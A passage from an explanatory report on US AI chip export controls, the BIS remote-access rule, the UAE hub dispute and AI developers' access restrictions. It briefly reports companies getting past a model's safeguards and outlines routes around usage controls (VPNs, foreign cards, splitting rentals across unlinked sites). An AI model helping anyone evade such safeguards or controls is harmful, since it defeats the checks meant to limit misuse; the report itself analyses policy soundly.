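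Soliman answers that Ukraine has built computing infrastructure under constant Russian attack. But after the 2022 invasion, Ukraine also moved much of its government's data to cloud services in other countries, so its experience supports spreading services abroad at least as well as it supports putting a large share of the world's AI capacity within range of Iranian missiles.

### The dispute over MGX

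BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX but gave no reason for singling out the company. In May 2025 MGX had used USD1, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Trump's family, issues USD1.

A token of this kind can make a lot of money for its issuer. The issuer receives a dollar for each token and invests it, mainly in US government debt. For example, $2 billion invested at 4 per cent would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

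In a second deal, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an Abu Dhabi firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence Through His Family's Crypto* (2026). Tahnoon also leads MGX and controls G42. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale.

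Senator Warren objected on the day BIS announced the rule. In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she linked the payment to the new treatment of G42 and MGX. She also called the arrangement a "corrupt deal" and asked for Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews. The August letter included a request to Lutnick for any security analysis the department had done before the change.

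Kessler told a House committee in July that he hadn't discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives, and called the rule one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House denies any conflict of interest and says a trust managed by Trump's children holds the president's assets. A World Liberty spokesman said in February that any link between the stake and chip policy was "100% false". When asked in November whether foreign investors thought they were buying influence, Trump said he didn't know.

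MGX has explained only its choice of token. It told Forbes (2025) that it had considered business suitability, the currency of the assets behind the token and "compliance history". The last reason is odd because USD1 was brand new and had little history to consider.

No public evidence shows that the payments bought the rule. A report by Democratic staff of the Banking Committee in June 2026 described a pattern of Emirati investments followed by favourable American decisions, but did not establish a bargain, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business as Reported $500M UAE Stake Raises* (2026). The promise to MGX may be worth less than it seems and would mainly save time, because BIS already presumes that it will approve licences for the UAE.

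The next evidence could come from internal documents after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, when Warren is expected to chair the committee. Until then, the dispute is a good reason to look for independent evidence on Emirati security instead of relying on the Commerce Department's assurances, but it does not show whether a hub with properly checked operators would be safe.

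### The threatened tax

At a news conference on 20 November 2026, Trump said American companies could build data centres abroad, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them." He argued that otherwise "China will take all of them", and admitted he hadn't yet told his officials, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. He also said he would block a project in Finland, where Google plans to invest $15 billion, according to a BBC report in TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*.

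Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he still hadn't discussed the idea with Trump. He took its aim to be avoiding a repeat of chipmaking, where the United States came to depend on foreign factories. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chip factory depends on skills that take decades to build up, whereas most of the money in a data centre goes on equipment that will need replacing within several years.

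Brad Smith of Microsoft replied that most data centres provide ordinary cloud services and have to be near customers. "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey," he said, in NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*. But many AI services can work over that distance. The two places are about 6,600 km apart, so a round trip takes at least 66 ms, which hardly matters in a typed chat. Smith's argument is stronger for video games and for customers whose laws keep their data in Europe. He was open to discussing a requirement to train the most advanced models in the United States, which would still allow inference abroad.

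By early December the administration was not known to have proposed a rate, a start date or a legal basis. Congress holds the power to tax. The tariffs the administration proposed on 25 November are separate and exempt servers and chips, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

The tax could also work against its stated purpose. Because G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus and probably owns its chips, a tax on American companies that build abroad might miss that campus and fall on Google's own data centre in Finland. Companies could avoid the tax by letting foreign partners own more of the equipment, which would leave the United States with less control. Foreign competitors would welcome restrictions on American infrastructure suppliers. Ammar Alali, who runs a Saudi company that cools data centres, told The National that such restrictions would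 be "fantastic news for us".

### Facts and aims

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. If Huawei filled a 100 MW data centre in the Gulf with its own chips, the warning about Chinese substitutes would become much more persuasive. If American companies had many chips they could not yet power, exports would take little computing capacity away from the United States. Investigators could also learn whether Chinese users had obtained computing power from Emirati sites, though a lack of known cases would mean little if nobody had looked carefully.

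Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose everyone accepted that China could export a million good AI chips a year by 2028. Someone who wants most of the world to run on American technology would sell American chips faster, to win customers before the Chinese chips arrived. Someone who mainly wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones might still keep scarce chips at home and let China have the customers. A third person might refuse to supply an authoritarian government even if it could buy the same computing power from China.

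People also disagree about what makes capacity American. Under the exports programme, using chips and models from American companies can be enough. The demand that G42 become a US company is based on ownership, while Trump's tax is based on location. Google would own the Finnish data centre, so it would be American by ownership but not by location. Finland belongs to NATO and faces no destination-based licence requirement for advanced chips. Most of the arguments about Emirati smuggling and repression don't apply there, so the remaining objection is that the data centre would be outside the United States.

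## Who may rent American chips in a foreign data centre?

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that cloud computing fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

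The advice became important after October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of chips that anyone could previously buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably took some of the chips on to China, but renting appeared to be legal, so most companies had no need to smuggle.

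Where chips needed a licence, BIS could restrict their rental by attaching conditions to it. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026), requires the buyer to block unauthorised remote access. But a data centre in Malaysia needed no licence for its chips at that time. In May, BIS issued a reminder that companies with Chinese parents need licences even abroad, but this didn't restrict renting either, because a tenant doesn't receive any chips.

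BIS tried to close the gap with the remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Controlling a service through the hardware

The main part of the rule is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

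The tenant never applies for the licence. The supplier does, or the data centre's operator if the chips are already in place.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Its deeper worries are that computing power could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean what almost everyone else calls AI, not machines that outthink people. The rule describes software that recommends products to shoppers as an "SI tool", for example.

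American operators get no exemption. Microsoft and G42 are both on the approved list for the UAE, but the list removes only the licence requirement based on destination. Nvidia would still need a licence to supply either company's Abu Dhabi site if it knew the site was serving restricted-country companies above the threshold.

According to the National Law Review article, a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported, so section 744.24 does not cover a Chinese company that rents it. The same company could therefore face a stricter rule in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia. This difference is reasonable in part because American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia and serve its owner with a court order. But it also means that BIS has not banned Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely.

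BIS will review licence applications case by case. This is milder than its presumption against selling the best chips to China, and the milder policy makes some sense because rented access is easier to take back than a chip that has been sold. Licence exceptions, which let exporters skip an application in standard situations, do not apply.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP score gives the number of chips that restricted-country companies can use before the licence requirement applies. The scores below come from the National Law Review article.

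| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

With 757 H100s, the total is 11,984,824, just under the limit. The GB300 systems planned for Stargate UAE use B300 chips, 72 to a rack, so three racks stay below the limit and four exceed it. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100s here because its TPP score is highest with four-bit numbers. With eight-bit numbers, it is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

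Epoch AI estimates that the first two Stargate UAE buildings would hold roughly 100,000 of these chips. Companies from restricted countries would exceed the threshold by using 223 of them, or about one in 450. Those 223 chips would draw less than half a megawatt, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS told exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 MW. The threshold is also less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly exemption for small orders.

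The threshold applies to the combined computing power that companies from restricted countries can use at the data centre, not to the size of the shipment. If Chinese tenants already have access to 1,000 H100s at a site, the site's supplier needs a licence to send even one replacement server.

The limit also applies to how much capacity companies from restricted countries use at once, regardless of how long they use it. They could use 700 H100s all year (6.1 million chip-hours) without exceeding it, but would exceed it by using 800 for a single weekend (about 38,000 chip-hours).

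A customer willing to wait could do a lot of training below the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. The same work would take 757 H100s about five months. V3 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a developer trying to match those would need many times more chips. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading model at one site, but a much smaller obstacle to training a modest model or running a finished one.

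BIS set the limit in TPP, so the permitted number of chips will fall as chips improve. For a chip with twice the TPP of the B300, the permitted number would be 111.

### Linked data centres

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its tenants' chips between buildings. BIS adds together the capacity at "linked data centers", which it defines as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". Sites need only a digital connection to count as linked. If the UAE split the Abu Dhabi campus into several sites that share work, restricted-country companies' capacity at all of them would count towards one total.

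A broader reading of the definition could link most of a large cloud company's data centres, because these companies route requests between continents, as Amazon does with its worldwide option. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with many sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. This would give up some of the savings from sharing chips.

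A Chinese company could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators whose sites are not connected to one another. Each site would stay under the limit if it had no other such customers. This arrangement would work well for answering users' questions, though poorly for training one model. If the company's own software spread requests across all ten sites, BIS might argue that the company had linked them. That argument might fail, because the definition was clearly written with operators' networks in mind.

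### What the seller has to find out

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that a particular use is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

BIS expects the supplier to collect information about how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to hand that information over. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A small operator that keeps poor records could therefore lose its supply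 of chips even if it has no Chinese customers.

The questions about ownership go beyond the definition of a restricted-country company, which depends on where the company is headquartered. BIS wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight read the wording as taking a broad view of who counts as an ultimate parent, covering control as well as ownership. If a Beijing company owned 30 per cent of a Singapore start-up but chose most of its directors, a careful supplier would not assume the start-up was outside the rule.

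A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on know-your-customer checks. BIS can also settle doubtful cases by telling a company that particular shipments need a licence.

### When the tenant changes

Suppose an operator in Abu Dhabi installs 1,000 H100s for a local bank. A year later the bank leaves and a Beijing company takes over the machines. BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips haven't moved and the operator still owns them, so the operator needs authorisation before the Beijing company can start work. According to WilmerHale, the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

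Data centres that provided a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that it includes anything above 12 million TPP.

The operator has to obtain the licence in that time, so even one that applies promptly depends on how fast BIS works. An operator that has bought all the chips it needs could hold out against the threat for a while, but a hub that is still filling its buildings could not.

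### An older rule with a new reading

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. An October 2023 control, in section 744.23 of the EAR, requires a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says this phrase has always covered chips shipped on such a company's behalf, including chips for a data centre where the company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. Many lawyers had taken the phrase to mean shipping chips to the company itself.

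The older control does not have the new 12 million TPP threshold. A Chinese company that rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data centre is far below that threshold but rents more than half of the capacity.

BIS advises anyone who has broken the older rule to report themselves. An operator that signed a large Chinese tenant in 2024, relying on the published advice that cloud services were outside the EAR, has to decide whether to report something it had good reason to think was legal. Disclosure usually reduces the civil penalty, which can reach twice the value of the transaction, but it also gives BIS the facts of the case.

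Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". The National Law Review article is harsher and accuses BIS of presenting something new as if it had been in place for years. BIS can reply that its old advice was about the service, whereas section 744.23 is about the shipment that made the service possible. That distinction is coherent, but it is much harder to argue that an ordinary company should have worked it out in 2023, particularly since BIS waited three years to explain it.

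### A Beijing company goes looking for chips

Suppose a Beijing technology company has a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary wants to rent 500 H100s from an operator in Abu Dhabi. The subsidiary counts as a restricted-country company because of its parent. The order comes to

500 × 15,832 = 7.9 million TPP

which is under the limit. The operator still has to look at its other tenants, because if restricted-country companies already use 258 H100s there, the new order takes the total over 12 million. It also has to look at the size of the building. If it holds fewer than 1,000 H100s and nothing else, the subsidiary would be using more than half of the capacity, and the 2023 control would apply to chips shipped for that purpose.

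Now the subsidiary asks for 500 H100s at each of two linked sites. The 1,000 chips together provide 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds the limit, although neither site's share does. The operator's supplier needs a licence if the operator has to buy the chips, and the operator needs one if the chips are already there and have been serving other customers. If the sites were not linked, each would count separately and the operator could fill the order without a licence, subject to the same checks on other tenants and on the size of each building.

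The Beijing company might instead pay an Emirati company to train a model for it on 1,000 rented H100s. BIS covers this arrangement too, even though the Emirati company is not a restricted-country company. Holland & Knight quote the rule's introduction, which extends the rule to a customer that trains, helps to train or provides models for a restricted-country company. The chip supplier would have to ask the operator whom the model was for, and the operator would have to ask its tenant.

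It is less clear how to count the computing power. If the Emirati company rented 1,000 H100s but used only 100 of them for the Beijing company's model, the relevant total could be 15.8 million TPP or 1.6 million. The smaller number fits the phrase computing power provided "for" a company. But to use it, the operator would have to trust its tenant's account of how it divided the work.

Finally, suppose the Beijing company runs an online shop and rents 2,000 H100s to decide which products each visitor sees. The rental exceeds the threshold, but section 744.24 exempts "commercial recommender systems", provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Social media companies can also use the exemption for software that chooses which posts to show.

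The shop would lose the exemption if it used the same chips to write product descriptions or run a customer-service chatbot, because BIS excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems incorporating generative models don't qualify. That could disqualify shops that use a language model to work out what a customer wants, even if customers see only a list of products.

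### Does using a model through an API count?

The bank in Nairobi uses the developer's model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's, and doesn't rent chips itself. If a Chinese bank did the same and its requests ran in Abu Dhabi, would it have "access" to American computing power?

A developer could argue that selling access to a model through an API wouldn't count as giving remote access to chips. BIS doesn't define remote access, but WilmerHale says the term generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. An API customer can't choose the chips, load its own programs or train a model from scratch. BIS's stated aim, according to Greenberg Traurig, is to keep restricted-country companies from using large volumes of chips remotely to train advanced models, which is very different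 from a bank asking a model about loan terms.

But parts of the rule fit API use quite well. The control covers access provided "to or for" a restricted-country company, and the introduction mentions a data centre's customer "providing SI models to" one. OpenAI will be a customer of the data centre in Abu Dhabi, and selling API access to a Chinese company could be described as providing it with a model. The phrase could also be read much more narrowly, to mean handing over a copy of the weights.

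The recommender exemption makes it almost certain that running a finished model on rented chips counts, because BIS would have had little reason to exempt software that ranks products for shoppers if only training counted. It doesn't settle the question about APIs, because a shop that rents chips to run its own software controls them in a way that an API customer does not.

Even if API use does count, TPP is an awkward way to measure it, because TPP describes a chip's capacity, while an API customer shares chips with thousands of others and uses each only briefly. An operator could count only the share of its chips' capacity that restricted-country companies use. At an illustrative 1,000 tokens a second each, 758 H100s would produce about 65 billion tokens a day. Few companies buy that many, but all of a popular model's restricted-country customers together might.

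An operator could also count every chip that might receive a request. One request from a Chinese customer to a model running on 1,000 H100s would then put the data centre over the limit. Under that reading, a rule about large volumes of computing power would require a licence to serve almost any restricted-country company from a hub, which seems well beyond what BIS intended.

The threshold is probably best read as counting heavy API use by the capacity it takes up and ignoring occasional use. A cautious operator may still prefer to have no such customers. The threshold also refers to companies, so a private person in Shanghai who uses a chatbot doesn't obviously count towards it.

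Published models raise a similar difficulty. If an Emirati developer trained a model on 1,000 H100s and published the weights, Chinese companies could download them on the first day. Treating publication as "providing" the model to those companies would restore much of the control on weights that BIS had just abolished, but only for developers outside the United States.

### Did BIS have the power to do this?

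The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", a phrase reported by TechCrunch and repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the seller knows that the buyer will use them for something forbidden, such as making missiles. By the same reasoning, the argument goes, BIS can refuse to license a chip because of whom a data centre will serve with it.

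WilmerHale doubt that this covers everything in the rule. In their view, BIS is claiming power over a service that foreign companies perform abroad, after years of advising that its rules did not cover that service. They also point out that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require licences for foreign users who access controlled items through a cloud network or similar system, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). On that description, it could cover chips in Virginia as well as in Abu Dhabi. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick,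 a Pennsylvania Republican, had gone to the same committee in December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*.

Neither bill had become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to start again in the new Congress. The House vote suggests that a new version would be popular there, but one chamber's support doesn't settle how a court would interpret what the 2018 act allows.

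BIS's support for the bill is awkward for its case but doesn't defeat it. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have, since a clear statute saves years of argument. The outcome depends more on which part of the rule someone challenges.

BIS has the strongest case for controlling new shipments, where a supplier exports a chip knowing its intended use and BIS forbids that use without a licence. Its case is more doubtful when only the tenant changes, but the EAR already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, and BIS can argue that serving a Beijing company is a different end use from serving a local bank.

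The demand on existing services looks legally weakest. If a data centre was renting chips to a Chinese company in October 2026 and carries on, there is no export and no change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. BIS may not need one, because it can refuse to license the data centre's next order of chips. That threat is powerful, but it doesn't give BIS legal authority over the service.

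Challenging BIS in court would be hard. The 2018 act exempts its decisions from the usual statute for suing federal agencies, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had acted wholly outside its powers, or wait and defend itself against a penalty. The companies with the most to gain from a lawsuit also need BIS's goodwill for their next licence. A 2024 change does help challengers, because American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

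### Disagreement in Washington and pressure abroad

BIS described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. Agencies rarely say in public that others wrote their rules. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

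BIS is also pressuring host countries. It says it is pursuing further consequences for countries and companies that evade the rule, including import restrictions, worse status in the export control system, and placement on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations.

Malaysia had begun to act before BIS released the rule. Its trade minister said earlier in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures could help Malaysian companies when they apply for chip licences. Import records would help to find missing chips, and electricity use would show roughly how heavily the rest were being used. But section 744.24 depends on identifying the tenants, which neither disclosure would do.

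Operators can object to the rule through BIS's public comment process. Morrison Foerster says the points most worth raising are the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding linked sites together. Comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before the deadline for existing services. Some operators will therefore probably have to apply for licences, or drop their Chinese tenants, before they know whether BIS will change either.

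## Who may use the AI models that run there?

A model's developer mostly decides who may use it, and the location of the chips makes little difference. OpenAI can refuse a user in a country it doesn't support whether the request would run in Abu Dhabi or Texas. American export rules barely affected who could query a model until June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to keep foreigners off its two most advanced models.

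### Countries and payment cards

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where people may use its services. Under OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend anyone who uses the services, or offers them to others, anywhere else. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of excluded countries, but Belarus, China and Cuba are missing from the supported list. Afghanistan and the Central African Republic are on it, so war and poverty don't by themselves keep a country off. Anthropic's *Where is the Claude API supported?* (2026) also refers customers to a list on the company's website, and Google's list for its Gemini API leaves out mainland China.

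The ban on offering access to others affects the bank in Nairobi because the bank, not the woman asking about a loan, is the developer's customer. If another of the bank's customers opens the app on a trip to Shanghai, the developer sees an ordinary request from the bank's servers. Only the bank can tell where the phone is, so it must apply the rule or risk losing its whole account.

OpenAI checks both location and payment. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, someone with an account from a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one, and the problem may continue after they return. OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unsupported country. A virtual private network, which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else, gets around the first check, and a bank card from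 a supported country gets around the second, so the checks work best against people who make little effort to evade them.

### Who owns the customer?

A company can get round a country list more easily, by setting up a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic admitted in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese and other barred businesses had kept using Claude this way. On 4 September 2025 it banned any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

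Anthropic's ownership rule differs from the US export test, which looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 per cent of an Emirati start-up. None of them is its parent, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might not treat it as a restricted-country company. Anthropic would refuse it because together they own 60 per cent. OpenAI's published country rule depends on location, so the Singapore office of a Beijing company would pass it. Dawn quoted a description of Anthropic's rule as the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

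Anthropic gave two main reasons for blocking sales to Chinese firms. Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. Companies could also use Claude's answers to train rival models, which is known as distillation. An executive accepted that the ban would affect revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

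Enforcing the ban means finding out who owns a customer, and many company registers don't show that. The Decoder reported that the ban covers indirect access as well as direct customers. Indirect access is harder to police. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells Claude through its cloud, the seller holds the customer's account, so Anthropic has to rely on the seller's checks or carry out its own on a customer it may never have dealt with.

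Much of the Claude traffic at a Gulf hub would probably come through sellers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists those three, but not Anthropic, among the American companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a licence. The ownership checks that BIS has expected of foreign data centres since November could help Anthropic too, if the operators share what they find.

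Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists regions in Europe, North America and parts of Asia-Pacific where customers can choose to have their requests processed, but none in the Gulf. Gulf customers can use the worldwide service but can't buy a guarantee that their requests will be processed nearby.

### What an approved customer may do

Developers also restrict what people may do with a model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the company's usage policy part of the contract. The woman in Nairobi has no such contract with the developer, but the bank does, and it must pass the limits on to her through its own terms and software.

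A contract does little to stop someone who is willing to lie, so developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and watch for abuse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the bank used Fable 5, Anthropic would keep its customers' loan questions for a month, and people who had done nothing wrong would lose some privacy.

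Identity checks let a developer relax the safeguards for some customers. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some API customers for a government identity document before giving them access to its most advanced models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to give vetted organisations stronger hacking abilities for particular defensive tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and far fewer people may use it, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One set of weights in Abu Dhabi could therefore serve a bank, a power company's security team and a member of the public, each with different permissions.

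### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Digital Today, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including the US government, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June it expanded the programme, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

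Anthropic chose the partners after several weeks of work with the US government, the security industry and others. It looked for organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Anthropic gave the number of countries but not the number of organisations in each. If the United States is one of the 16 or more, at least 15 of the new partners are abroad, and possibly many more. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes the Financial Times, which named 14 of the countries. Eight are in western Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia,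 though an unnamed country could be.

Countries without a partner still benefit when a partner fixes software they also use. Bellan's *Anthropic expands AI-powered cybersecurity program Project Glasswing to 150 organizations* lists Samsung, SK Hynix and Swift among the participants. Swift carries payment messages between banks worldwide, so a repair there also helps banks in Nairobi, but it doesn't protect a Kenyan company's own lending software. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack on a system that only Kenyans use couldn't affect 100 million people, the number Anthropic estimated for an attack on most partners.

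Starting with the most widely used software was reasonable, since each repair there protects the most people, but few organisations were admitted. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would need the best defensive tools, and about 200 had this one, or at most one in a thousand. It also expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. An attacker might therefore use such a model against a bank outside the programme before the bank could use one to find its own flaws. Anthropic said it planned to admit more organisations in the United States and overseas.

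The US government soon took a more direct part in choosing users. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws.

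A second letter, on 26 June, allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations. The same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

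The department lifted all the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

### Is an answer an export?

The June order depended on the claim that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the Commerce Department cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence by letter when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order covered every foreign person worldwide,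 which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented for a power of that kind.

US law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California, it has made a "deemed export" to India. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user receives neither, because the user sends a question, gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, design or code. In 2016, BIS wrote that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

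The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers could give away part of the technology, because a company that collects enough of them can train its own model to imitate the original, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. The comparison is good, but distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a large program, and the government could argue that this difference matters.

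Under a narrower theory, an answer would count as technology only if it contained what someone needs to make a controlled item. That could cover detailed weapons instructions and would exclude the loan question. But it doesn't fit the June letter, which applied to two whole models and named no controlled items that their answers might help someone make.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The legal theory behind the controls is weak, but BIS could send another such letter to any developer, and few would keep serving foreign users while they contested it.

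### Moving the weights abroad

A developer that wants to serve a model from Abu Dhabi has to put a copy of the weights there, which is much closer to an ordinary export than letting customers query the model. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. An engineer at the hub who can copy the weights is therefore in a very different legal position from a customer who can only ask the model questions.

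The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a control written for this, under the classification number 4E091. It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it sustained 40 per cent of that during training, which is an illustrative figure, reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 990 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

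or about 25 times what DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, unless an exception applied. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, BIS would have presumed approval for close partners such as Britain and Japan, and denial elsewhere, including the UAE. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that closed models weaker than the best model with published weights were exempt, and that the most advanced weights could go abroad only under strict security conditions. To help enforce the rule, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* advised cloud companies to ask customers from outside the partner countries whether they meant to export any controlled model they were getting help to train.

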